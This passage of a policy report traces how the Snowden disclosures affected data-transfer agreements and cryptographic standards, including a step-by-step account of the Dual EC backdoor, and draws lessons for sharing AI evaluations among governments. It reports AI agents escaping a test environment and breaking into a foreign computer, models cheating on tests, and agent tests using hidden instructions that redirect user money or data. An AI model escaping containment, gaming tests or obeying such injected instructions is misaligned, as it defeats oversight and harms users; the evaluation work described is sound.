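Dilma Rousseff, Brazil's president, postponed a state visit to Washington and told the UN General Assembly in September 2013 that the spying broke international law. She proposed an international framework for governing the internet. Her government then added a clause to a pending internet bill, the Marco Civil, that would have let it force foreign companies to store Brazilians' data in Brazil. Companies and many members of Congress objected, and the government dropped the clause in March 2014 to get the bill passed.

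Rousseff signed the law in April at NETmundial, a conference in São Paulo where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners drew up principles for the internet. The outcome was not binding, and Russia and Cuba dissented from it. A month before the conference, the United States had announced it would give up its oversight of the internet's naming system, which it did in 2016. Washington had promised this in the late 1990s, so the disclosures probably sped up the decision rather than prompting it. Brazil's response led to more international cooperation on the internet, at least on paper, and the part that would have divided the network never became law.

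Germany wanted an agreement with the United States that neither country would spy on the other, and in August 2013 Merkel's chief of staff said that Washington had offered one. The talks had failed by early 2014, and that May Obama said that the United States had no such blanket agreement with any country. Emails that German media published in 2015 suggest that American officials had never committed to one with Germany. It is hard to see how such an agreement could have worked, because neither side could have verified it without exposing its intelligence operations, and every other ally would have asked for the same.

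Other governments passed data-localisation laws, which require companies to store or process data inside the country. The best-known count is by Nigel Cory and Luke Dascoli of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes such laws. They found 67 measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021, including both explicit requirements and rules that make sending data abroad so difficult that companies keep it at home. The OECD, which counts only explicit requirements, found 92 measures in 39 countries in 2021, more than half of them from the previous five years or so, and 100 in 40 countries in early 2023. In both counts, a narrow rule about health records and a general rule about all personal data each count as one measure, so the totals show how common localisation is but not how much data it affects.

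Data localisation laws did become more common, but the timing fits the disclosures poorly. Most of the growth came several years later, and some of these laws were already under way. Indonesia adopted a localisation rule in 2012, and Vietnam was drafting one before the first story appeared. Russia passed its main law in July 2014, citing the protection of its citizens' data while also tightening control over what they could read online. Governments can more easily obtain data stored in their own country, so some would have wanted these laws anyway, and the disclosures gave them a respectable reason.

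### Forecasts of lost revenue

In August 2013 Daniel Castro of ITIF estimated that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. He assumed they would lose 10% of the foreign market to European and Asian competitors in the low estimate and 20% in the high one. For the low estimate he drew on an industry survey in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought the loss could reach $180 billion by 2016, because American customers might also leave and other countries' providers would come under similar suspicion.

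American companies did lose some business after the disclosures. Germany's interior ministry ended a contract with the telecoms company Verizon in 2014. Cisco, which makes network equipment, reported in November 2013 that quarterly orders had fallen by 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia, though its executives attributed only part of the decline to the disclosures. The lost sales were mostly to governments or in countries whose governments influence what companies buy.

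The predicted flight from American cloud services did not happen. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016, though it might have grown faster without the disclosures. Market shares are a better test. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, found that European providers' share of the European market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. These figures start too late to rule out a brief shift to European providers just after 2013, but they rule out a lasting one.

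In 2015 Microsoft also announced a German cloud service in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customers' data, so that Microsoft could not hand it over on its own. Customers paid more for this protection and got fewer features than in the ordinary service. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021.

### What the disclosures caused

The disclosures had their clearest effect on Safe Harbor. Schrems built his complaint on the published documents, which gave him evidence that earlier litigants had lacked. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers and human rights groups, could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. European courts apply different rules on who may sue, but the comparison still shows how much harder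 it was to challenge surveillance on suspicion alone.

Safe Harbor might have fallen eventually without Snowden. German regulators had told companies in 2010 not to rely on an American firm's word that it had joined the scheme. The Court of Justice was also growing stricter after the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights became binding in 2009. In April 2014 it annulled an EU law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls, in a case that campaigners had begun in Ireland in 2006. So its ruling against Safe Harbor was not simply retaliation against the Americans. The disclosures probably determined when Safe Harbor fell, and they made surveillance the ground for the ruling.

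The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, was also under way before the disclosures. The Commission proposed it in January 2012. Under American pressure, it had removed from an earlier draft a clause that limited the transfer of data to foreign authorities. After the disclosures, the European Parliament restored a version of that clause. The disclosures similarly sped up or strengthened existing plans for other changes that people often trace to 2013.

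Much cooperation continued after the disclosures. Trade talks between the EU and the United States opened in July 2013 as planned. In October the European Parliament voted in favour of suspending an agreement that gives the US Treasury access to European bank-transfer data for tracing terrorist funds. Only the Commission could propose the suspension, and it declined because it had found no proof of a breach.

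Intelligence cooperation contrasted most with the public anger. In 2015 Germany learned that its foreign intelligence service, the BND, had been searching its intercepts for the NSA, using terms aimed at European companies and officials. The BND stopped giving the NSA some internet data when the NSA would not justify its search terms, but had resumed by January 2016. Denmark's military intelligence service also helped the NSA spy on German, French and other politicians between 2012 and 2014, according to a 2021 report by the Danish broadcaster DR.

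European governments had surveillance secrets of their own. German media reported in 2014 that the BND had intercepted calls by two American secretaries of state, Hillary Clinton and John Kerry. In 2016 the German parliament gave the BND's surveillance of foreigners a firmer legal basis instead of ending it. More recently, European services have been buying information that they would otherwise have to intercept. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, finds that governments increasingly buy personal data generated by apps and online platforms. Journalists had already shown that anyone could easily obtain 3.6 billion location points covering millions of people, including soldiers.

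Interface's researchers asked officials from bodies that supervise European intelligence services what they could see of the services' data purchases. All but one of the delegations said that nobody informs them of new contracts, and none can delay or block one. Most said they could not report publicly on the scale of the purchases. No delegation had inspected how services share bought data with domestic or foreign partners, though most had the power to do so. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«استخبارات الإعلانات» تعزز قدرات المراقبة وتثير تساؤلات قانونية*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that the study drew on 11 oversight bodies and that some agencies use front companies to hide their interest. The sample is small and the respondents could describe only what they knew, but their limited knowledge, if anything, strengthens the finding that oversight bodies are poorly informed.

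Germany is a good example because its government complained loudly in 2013. Its parliament's research service found no clear legal basis for intelligence agencies to use advertising data, according to about:intel's *Wanted* (2026). Meineck's *Bundesregierung macht Datenkauf zum Staatsgeheimnis* (2025) reports that the government will not say whether its agencies buy from data brokers. Wetzling and Dietrich's *Disproportionate use of commercially and publicly available data* (2022) had already called the use of such data the next frontier of intelligence reform.

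European intelligence services continued both the surveillance and the cooperation, which counts against the idea that Europeans withdrew from cooperation because they objected to surveillance itself. This doesn't excuse American surveillance or make the Court's objections to it wrong. The disclosures broke agreements that an ordinary citizen could challenge in court, but the governments replaced each one, the first after nine months and the second after three years. On this evidence, surveillance revelations can destroy particular agreements and they make the replacements harder to write and less secure, but they don't break up international cooperation as a whole.

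### What carries over to AI

A government that relies on American tests of an AI model, or on American chips, has much the same reason as Europe to doubt that the United States will keep its promises. The framework's history suggests that an oversight body is a weak remedy when the government that made the promise can also remove the body's members. CAISI's silence since June 2026 likewise resulted from an instruction, not a change in the law.

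The difference between public and secret arrangements should also apply to AI cooperation. Testing bodies that exchange results quietly are more like the intelligence services than like Safe Harbor, so a spying scandal would probably damage them less than it would a standard that a parliament has written into law.

Agreements on AI testing have no obvious counterpart to the courts that ruled on data transfers. Schrems and Latombe could sue because EU law gives individuals rights over their data and allows it to be sent abroad only if it is protected there. No similar rule requires another country's AI tests to be as good as Europe's. An exchange of test results can therefore lapse without anyone having to explain why and without a court setting out how to repair it. The two Schrems judgments were damaging, but they also gave American negotiators a fairly precise list of defects.

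When an agreement on data failed, companies added standard clauses to their contracts and went on sending the data. A foreign institute has no equivalent fallback if a developer or the US government stops giving it access to an unreleased AI model, and has to wait for the release.

Bargaining power is also different in AI. American companies wanted European customers, which gave the United States a reason to amend its surveillance rules three times in a decade. Frontier models and advanced chips are mostly things the United States has and other countries want. Those countries may distrust the United States more than they did in 2013 and still find it harder to stop relying on it.

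The case is also least informative about the most dangerous relationship, the one between the United States and China. Europe and the United States were allies with decades of shared intelligence work, which continued through the scandal partly because both sides needed it against common enemies. The United States and China have no comparable ties to rely on.

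## Technical standards when one author is suspected

Distrust affects technical standards as well as agreements on data or chips. Anyone can read a standard, but few readers can judge its technical choices, and most adopt it because they trust the people who wrote it. The documents that Edward Snowden released in 2013 suggested that the NSA had abused this trust to spread a weak encryption standard around the world. In 2018, the resulting suspicion kept two other NSA designs out of a standard, although nobody had broken them.

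### The random-number generator

Encryption depends on unpredictable numbers, because an attacker who can predict a program's secret key can read its messages however strong the cipher is. Computers produce these numbers with a generator, which keeps a secret internal number called its state. The generator uses the state to calculate each output and then the next state. Some outputs become public because the protocol that protects web pages sends some random numbers unencrypted.

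The NSA designed one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC for short). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that now houses CAISI, made it a standard in 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together by a fixed rule. Adding a point $P$ to itself $s$ times gives another point, $sP$. This is quick to do, but nobody knows a practical way to work out $s$ from $P$ and $sP$. The standard supplied two points, $P$ and $Q$. If $x(\cdot)$ means a point's first coordinate, a generator in state $s$ calculates

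$$r = x(sQ), \qquad s_{\text{next}} = x(sP),$$

and outputs $r$ without its first 16 bits.

There is always some number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. Working it out from the two points is impractical, but whoever chose the points could have chosen $d$ first. Someone who knows $d$ can break the generator in three steps:

1. Take one public output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. One of them gives the point $sQ$.
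2. Multiply that point by $d$. Since $d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$, the result is the point that the generator uses to calculate its next state.
3. Take the first coordinate, which is the next state, and calculate every later output, including those that become secret keys.

Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They could not use the official $Q$ because they did not know $d$, so they substituted a point of their own. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They did not accuse NIST of planting a back door. To fix the weakness, they suggested discarding more of each output or generating a new $Q$ for each user.

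NIST had already been warned in 2004. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces emails from that October in which NIST's John Kelsey asked a colleague on the drafting committee where $Q$ came from. The colleague replied that they could generate it by an open method, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the obvious choice would have been new, verifiably random points. Instead, NIST let users generate their own, and as far as it knew nobody did. The rules gave them little reason to, because a product could get US federal certification only with the NSA's points. After the 2007 presentation, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, and it kept the generator.

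By then, Dual EC had also become an international standard. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved an ISO draft on random numbers that did not include Dual EC. The American delegation objected to the whole draft and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with the NSA's elliptic curve points. ISO published the revised standard in 2005, before NIST finished its own.

In September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported that the NSA had a programme for weakening commercial encryption. According to the New York Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw in Dual EC. Reuters reported that December that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in its BSAFE software. No outsider has found $d$, so there is no mathematical proof that the NSA has it. But the agency's refusal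 to let anyone choose $Q$ openly is hard to explain innocently, especially given the payment. Bernstein, his co-authors and others showed that the flaw could be exploited in practice by putting their own points into BSAFE and breaking a protected web connection in under three seconds on a small research cluster.

In September 2013, NIST told users to stop using the generator. In 2014 it removed the generator from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014), and it finalised the change in 2015. ISO also withdrew its endorsement.

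The six years before that are less reassuring, because public criticism had found the flaw but no one with the power to withdraw the standard acted on it. *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (Schneier, 2007) told readers to use other generators from the same standard, and cryptographers thought the matter closed, but Dual EC remained in dozens of commercial products.

### Simon and Speck

In June 2013, the month of the first Snowden stories, the NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for small devices with little computing power, such as sensors. The United States proposed them to ISO in 2014.

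Several allied delegates suspected that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it could break them, according to iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a reprinted Reuters report. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, said he did not trust the designers. A German delegate wrote that all seven of his country's experts were very concerned. Delegates also complained on technical grounds that the NSA had not explained its design choices or which attacks it had tried, and that it was unclear who needed the ciphers. According to Tech Monitor, ISO already had two ciphers for small devices, PRESENT and CLEFIA. The retired head of the NSA's defensive division also questioned the need for more.

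The designers at first argued that explaining the design was not their job, but changed their minds after losing a ballot in early 2017. Both ciphers scramble data in repeated rounds, and the usual measure of safety is the margin, the share of rounds that the best known attack does not break. In *Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK*, Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues (2017) claimed a margin of more than 25% for every version. Opponents recalculated the margins from the designers' own statements and got as little as 12.5% for some versions of Simon and no more than 18.2% for any version of Speck. The designers replied that the critics had treated a cautious upper bound as an estimate, and they revised the paper.

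Delegates also asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The designers refused to answer. An honest agency might also refuse, because the answer would show foreign governments which ciphers it could break, but the delegates had no other way to rule out the danger they were worried about. Inspections raise the same transparency-security trade-off.

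| Decision | In favour | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot, early 2017 | 15 | 8 | Just short of two-thirds |
| Ballot, August 2017 | 15 | 7 | Above two-thirds, but opposition continued |
| Ballot, early 2018 | 14 | 8 | Short of two-thirds |
| Motion to cancel the project, April 2018 | 8 | 4 | Project cancelled, with 4 abstentions |

As a concession, the NSA dropped the weaker versions in 2017, which helped it win the August ballot. But ISO's rules define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, and a two-thirds vote is only a fallback when consensus is in doubt. The designers also hurt their case by serving as the project's editors, which made them responsible for answering objections to their own work. Tomer Ashur, a Belgian delegate who opposed the ciphers, accused them of attacking critics personally, according to Tech Monitor. The NSA's Neal Ziring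 replied that both ciphers were good and had survived years of analysis.

Ziring may have been right. The working group wrote that the rejection was not a judgement on the ciphers' security. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported them, pointed out that nobody had broken them, but he said that trust in US government participants had disappeared. ISO may therefore have rejected two sound ciphers, but it lost little because it had others.

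A design that fails in one committee can still become an ISO standard through another, for a narrower purpose. In November 2018, seven months after the cancellation, ISO published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio-frequency tags, the small chips that identify goods in a warehouse. A different subcommittee had handled the work. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* presents the publication of these standards as a practical success. The Simon standard passed a routine review in April 2024, according to the standards catalogue Genorma.

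### How the AI standards bodies work

ISO and IEC develop AI standards through SC 42, a subcommittee of their joint committee, JTC 1. A national standards body proposes a project, and if enough members agree, experts from companies, universities and governments draft the text. The national bodies then comment and vote. To pass the main vote, a draft needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Each country has one vote, however many experts it sends.

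SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management. A company that wants a certificate must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people. It must also consider a list of 38 safeguards and justify leaving any out, but it chooses its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. It does not have to run any particular test of a model, reach any score or publish its results. The certificate therefore shows that a company has a process for managing risk and follows it. Hugging Face could not have learned from it whether OpenAI's test environment could contain OpenAI's agents.

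Europe's own committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission requests these standards, and once it approves one, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. JTC 21 can adopt ISO texts, but it is writing its own standard for companies' quality management. The AI Act focuses on harm to people's health, safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company weigh such harm alongside its own objectives. JTC 21 missed its first deadline, in April 2025. Its standards mainly cover systems used for purposes such as hiring or medical care, not frontier models.

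In the United States, NIST began a project in March 2025 to write what it calls zero drafts. According to slides by NIST's Dunietz, NIST picks a topic with outside advice, publishes an outline and then a draft, collects comments, and submits the result to a standards body at an advanced stage. The first draft appeared in July 2026 and covers the documents that companies publish about their models and data, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST is also preparing a draft on testing. It plans to set out a general framework in which each organisation defines its own requirements, rather than focus on particular test methods.

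Foreign delegates may remember the last time the United States gave ISO a nearly finished text. The comparison is only partly fair, because anyone can comment on a zero draft, whereas Kelsey says that the public could not read the early drafts containing Dual EC and that US federal employees did most of the work. NIST's wider AI consortium is less open. It had grown to about 280 member organisations by 2026, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings or results.

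At a summit in December 2025, ISO, IEC and the ITU issued the Seoul Statement on AI standards. More than 300 people from 65 countries attended. According to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), the three organisations promised to consider social as well as technical questions, study how standards affect human rights, involve a wider range of people, and work with companies on training. These aims are reasonable and easy for rivals to agree to, but none of them deals with an author who has a conflict of interest or with how to test a dangerous model. The Atlantic Council (2024) had urged the AI safety institutes to bring their testing work to SC 42, which would help with the testing gap. The institutes' network has published guidance on good practice, but it did so outside ISO.

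### China's part

China, Russia and the United States were listed as participating members for the May 2026 meeting of ISO/IEC JTC 1. China has been involved in AI standards from the start. Members created the AI subcommittee, SC 42, at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, and it held its first meeting in Beijing the following April. The United States runs the subcommittee's secretariat. The subcommittee's chair, Wael Diab, worked for the Chinese company Huawei when he took the post, and his term now runs until the end of 2027.

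Some Western officials and analysts see China's activity in standards bodies as a state campaign for influence. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing facial-recognition standards at the ITU, which critics said paid too little attention to privacy. Chinese companies can also face pressure to vote patriotically. In 2016 Lenovo initially supported a rival to Huawei's proposal for part of the 5G mobile standard. When this became widely known in China two years later, the outcry led Lenovo's founder to publicly defend the company's loyalty.

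Others see this as ordinary participation. Companies everywhere promote standards that suit their products and patents, and many governments help them. World Trade Organization rules require members to base technical regulations on international standards where these are suitable, so a large exporter that stayed away would let others write the rules for its products. The United States holds the secretariats of JTC 1 and SC 42, and the clearest known case of a state manipulating an ISO standard is Dual EC.

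A delegation's behaviour is better evidence than its size. When asked why he had opposed the NSA's ciphers but not Russian and Chinese ones, Ashur said the Russian and Chinese designers were much more willing to answer questions. Willingness to answer doesn't prove honesty, though. The designers of a Russian hash function, which ISO adopted in 2018, had said they generated one of its tables at random. In 2019 the cryptographer Léo Perrin showed that the table had a structure very unlikely to arise by chance. Nobody has found an attack that uses this structure, but the episode shows why delegates should check answers as well as ask for them. Nothing comparable has come out about China's conduct in SC 42, but that is weak evidence because outsiders cannot see the subcommittee's working documents.

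### What a distrustful state can check

In cryptography, the first safeguard against a suspected author is to require a reason for each choice, but even a good reason can mislead. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, point out that how hard it is to sabotage a standard depends on what justification the public will accept. An author can try many respectable-looking methods in private and publish only the one that gives the desired result. The remedy is to agree on the method before anyone knows what it will produce.

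An AI test has no hidden number like $d$, but its author could choose tasks that miss a known danger or suit domestic companies. Foreign delegates have some reason to worry about this, because one of CAISI's aims is to shape the international environment to support the adoption of American AI (NIST, 2026). CAISI is therefore supposed to both measure AI models and help American companies sell theirs, much as the NSA both makes and breaks codes. The author of a test standard should have to explain why each kind of task is included, and the committee should agree on the rules for selecting tasks before seeing how any country's models perform.

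AI tests are harder to open to public attack than ciphers are. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. NIST relied on this when it chose its main encryption standard, AES. It invited entries from around the world, let competitors attack each other's designs for years, and in 2000 chose one by two Belgians. An AI test loses value when its questions become public, because developers can train models on them, deliberately or not. Questions about weapons may also be dangerous to publish. States could publish the test method and let outsiders look for flaws in it, while each state writes its own secret questions by the same rules. This protects the questions but makes scores from different countries harder to compare.

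A state that still has doubts can repeat the test. Suppose that a model succeeds in 12% of attempts at a simulated cyber-attack, and that two laboratories each run 100 independent attempts. Even if both are honest, their results will differ by more than nine percentage points about one time in twenty. With 1,000 attempts each, the corresponding gap is about three points. A standard therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the model's tools and how large a difference is suspicious. Otherwise states may accuse an honest laboratory of cheating, or accept a dishonest one's claim that the difference was due to chance. The second laboratory also needs access to the same version of the model, which no standards body can provide.

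Voting rules let the opponents of Simon and Speck insist on answers, but they offer limited protection. In the first ballot 26 countries abstained, many presumably because they lacked the expertise to judge a cipher. Few countries can judge tests of frontier models either, so a small group of experts could easily decide the outcome. ISO would do better to keep an author's employees from editing that author's proposal. The EU instead adopted a regulation in December 2022 that lets only national standards bodies make the main decisions on standards the Commission requests, partly because of worries about the influence of foreign companies. This may reassure Europeans, but it gives Americans and Chinese no more reason to trust the result.

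The last protection is having an alternative. ISO could easily reject Simon and Speck because it already had PRESENT and CLEFIA. Users of Dual EC were formally allowed to generate their own points, but would lose federal certification if they did. AI standards could develop the same problem. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and the European standards are formally voluntary too, since a company may show that it complies with the AI Act in another way. But doing so takes more work and carries more legal risk, so many companies will use the standard whether or not they trust it. A regulator that wants companies to have a real alternative should accept at least two test methods from different authors.

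### One text, two pass marks

Suppose two states, A and B, adopt the same international standard for testing whether a model can carry out a cyber-attack. A bars the release of any model that succeeds in more than 5% of attempts, and B sets the limit at 20%. A model that succeeds in 12% of attempts can be released in B but not in A, although both governments can truthfully say they apply the standard.

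If the text fixes the tasks, tools and number of attempts, the two states have standardised a measurement. State A can use state B's score without repeating the test, but it can't rely on B's approval, because B may set a different pass mark. Shared measurements with different limits are common in other fields. When Scotland lowered its drink-driving limit in 2014, police still measured breath alcohol the same way, but a driver within England's limit could now be over Scotland's.

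If the text leaves those details to each organisation, as NIST plans for its draft on testing, the states have standardised much less. A might give the model one attempt at each task, while B gives it ten and counts a single success as a pass. A model with a 12% chance of success on each independent attempt would then score 12% in A and about 72% in B, since $1 - 0.88^{10} \approx 0.72$. If both states banned models that scored above 20%, A would allow the model and B would ban it. The governments would share a vocabulary and a list of steps, but they might mistake a difference in method for a disagreement about safety, or for bad faith.

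Distrustful states gain more from agreeing on how to measure a model's danger than from agreeing on the pass mark. They may differ in how much risk they will accept, and neither is likely to let the other decide. They should exchange scores and test settings as well as verdicts, so that state A can judge by its own standards how dangerous state B's models are. This would not protect A from those models, because an agent running in B can break into a computer in A, as Australia found with an American agent. Protection would need an agreement on limits, which is a political matter that standards bodies can't settle.

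The plan that the United Kingdom and Canada announced in October 2026 leaves room for such differences. The two governments promise to develop interoperable standards for AI security, so that each can recognise appropriate practices, and to identify priorities for future work on common international standards (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, 2026). Interoperable standards need not be identical, so each country could keep its own pass marks. Britain can start from its 2025 code of practice on AI cyber security, which became the basis of a European technical specification. But that code is mainly about protecting AI systems from attackers, not measuring what a model could do to others. Since Britain and Canada already share secret intelligence, they can settle many doubts about each other's tests privately, which the United States and China can't.

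## Sharing AI evaluations among allied governments

Britain and Canada can share secret test results with each other, but how far this settles their doubts depends on what they share. The table lists the options from least to most sensitive.

| What a government shares | What it risks | What the receiver can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Outsiders learn what the tests miss | Whether the method is sound, by trying it on any model it can get |
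| Summary results | Attackers learn which model suits them, and developers may resent a bad score | Almost nothing |
| Full transcripts of the model's instructions, answers and actions | Working attacks and company secrets may leak | Whether the graders were fair, and whether the model cheated or misunderstood the task |
| Questions on dangerous subjects | A leak helps weapon-makers, and developers may train models on the questions | Whether the questions measure the danger and, for models it can get, whether the scores hold up |
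| Access to an unreleased model | Someone may steal the model, or the ally may find flaws and exploit them | Nearly everything, including dangers that the first testers did not look for |

Allies rarely suspect each other of inventing evaluation results. They are more likely to doubt each other's competence, or whether the other will still be sharing in two years. A summary of the results helps with neither doubt. If an ally reports that it found no serious danger, the model may be harmless or the testers may have prompted it badly, and nobody can tell which without the transcripts.

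Governments don't own much of what they would be sharing. UK AISI needs a company's consent to offer an ally access to an unreleased model, and probably to pass on transcripts. In 2026 the US government also began deciding which foreigners could use certain models.

### The Network and its members

In November 2024 the United States brought together the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has never been a member.

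Several of these bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. The Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science when its members met in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes this as a change of focus towards the science of testing.

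According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI also takes part in the Network to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will advocate US interests there. Allies can accept this because they promote their own interests there too, and they all benefit from a common way of measuring. But these American aims give China a reason to distrust the Network's recommendations, even when the technical advice is sound.

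CAISI is also a weaker partner than the US position in the AI industry would suggest, because its budget is much smaller than UK AISI's and its leadership has been unstable. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. The more practical problem for allies is that they can't plan joint work around a partner whose leadership and publishing policy changed several times in one year.

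Britain took over as the Network's coordinator for 2026. In San Diego, the members had agreed on some general principles for testers, such as stating their aims in advance, reporting uncertainty and making their work repeatable. They had not agreed on how much information to share.

### The 2026 guidance

The members turned these principles into detailed advice in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which they completed for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is meant for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who work neither for the developer nor necessarily for a government. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. Its main rules are:

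1. Decide what the test is for, and define exactly what it is supposed to measure.
2. Choose existing tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for the models, and whose answers the models are unlikely to have seen in training.
3. Grade every model by the same criteria. The prompts may differ if the aim is to find the best that each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability.
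4. Divide the questions into three separate sets. Use two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Do not look at the last set until the settings are final.
5. Run each question several times and report the uncertainty. If a language model does the grading, compare a sample of its grades with human ones.
6. Keep complete logs, along with the exact version of the model, the company that hosted it and every setting.
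7. Read transcripts for signs that the model cheated, realised that it was being tested, or was running in a degraded form.

The fourth rule prevents testers from tuning their prompts to the questions they will report on. The Network calls breaking it one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. But the rule makes the final score less precise when a test has few questions. Cybench, a widely used set of hacking challenges, has 40 tasks, so the recommended split would leave 8 to 12 for the final score. One more success would raise that score by 8 to 13 percentage points. The Network says that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more than the percentage.

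The guidance leaves out the subjects governments most need to agree on. It doesn't cover agents in any depth, and it omits attempts to get round a model's safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, how much it would help a person do harm, and how to interpret results. A tester could follow every rule and learn nothing about whether a model would break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will turn to agents next.

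Several members also wrote papers on the questions left open in San Diego. Canada addressed the hardest one in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by its industry ministry, ISED. The paper argues that evaluators should disclose as much as they safely can, including at least the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. It also warns that a model scoring 87 out of 100 may be no better than one scoring 83.

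They would withhold from the public test material that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyber-attack, successful techniques for getting round safeguards, and a large share of the ordinary test questions, to keep them out of training data. The public would still get enough to understand a result. Trusted bodies such as the Network's members could get more under suitable controls, and the developer might need everything, including the weaknesses found.

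This arrangement is sensible and matches how allies already handle intelligence. But the Canadians don't specify what the controls should be or who decides whether a recipient has a legitimate need, so these difficult questions are left to be settled case by case. Membership of the Network doesn't oblige any government to share, and a member that wanted to keep a finding from the others could describe withholding it as selective disclosure.

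### What happened when the institutes tested together

The institutes have published three joint exercises, all on models that were already publicly available or that the testers did not name. In the first, between October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B three public tests, of school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. Their experts met weekly to compare each team's settings and how these affected the results. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, they wanted to learn how to test together, not to discover anything new about the model.

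The second exercise was larger. The original write-up, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as lead authors. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model was which, which suggests the institutes were unwilling to embarrass a developer even when testing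 public models.

The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, though scores in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English score. The models were weakest against attempts to trick them, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy questions, however, the models were safer in the best other language than in English, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

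The institutes also tested whether a language model could do the grading. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. In these cases, the tested model had usually given a warning and then the harmful help anyway. In one case, the tested model was asked whether a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. It explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the act.

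Human graders also struggled with borderline cases, and sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Some disagreements came from differences in national law rather than grading mistakes. The Canadian graders pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. It is still protected in Britain, where copyright lasts 20 years longer. A model that reproduced the whole poem would therefore break the law in Britain but not in Canada, and better grading would not make the two countries' verdicts agree.

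In July 2025 the institutes moved on to testing agents, without the United States. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes two sets of tests. Singapore led the first, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent came across a file or web page with hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to someone else.

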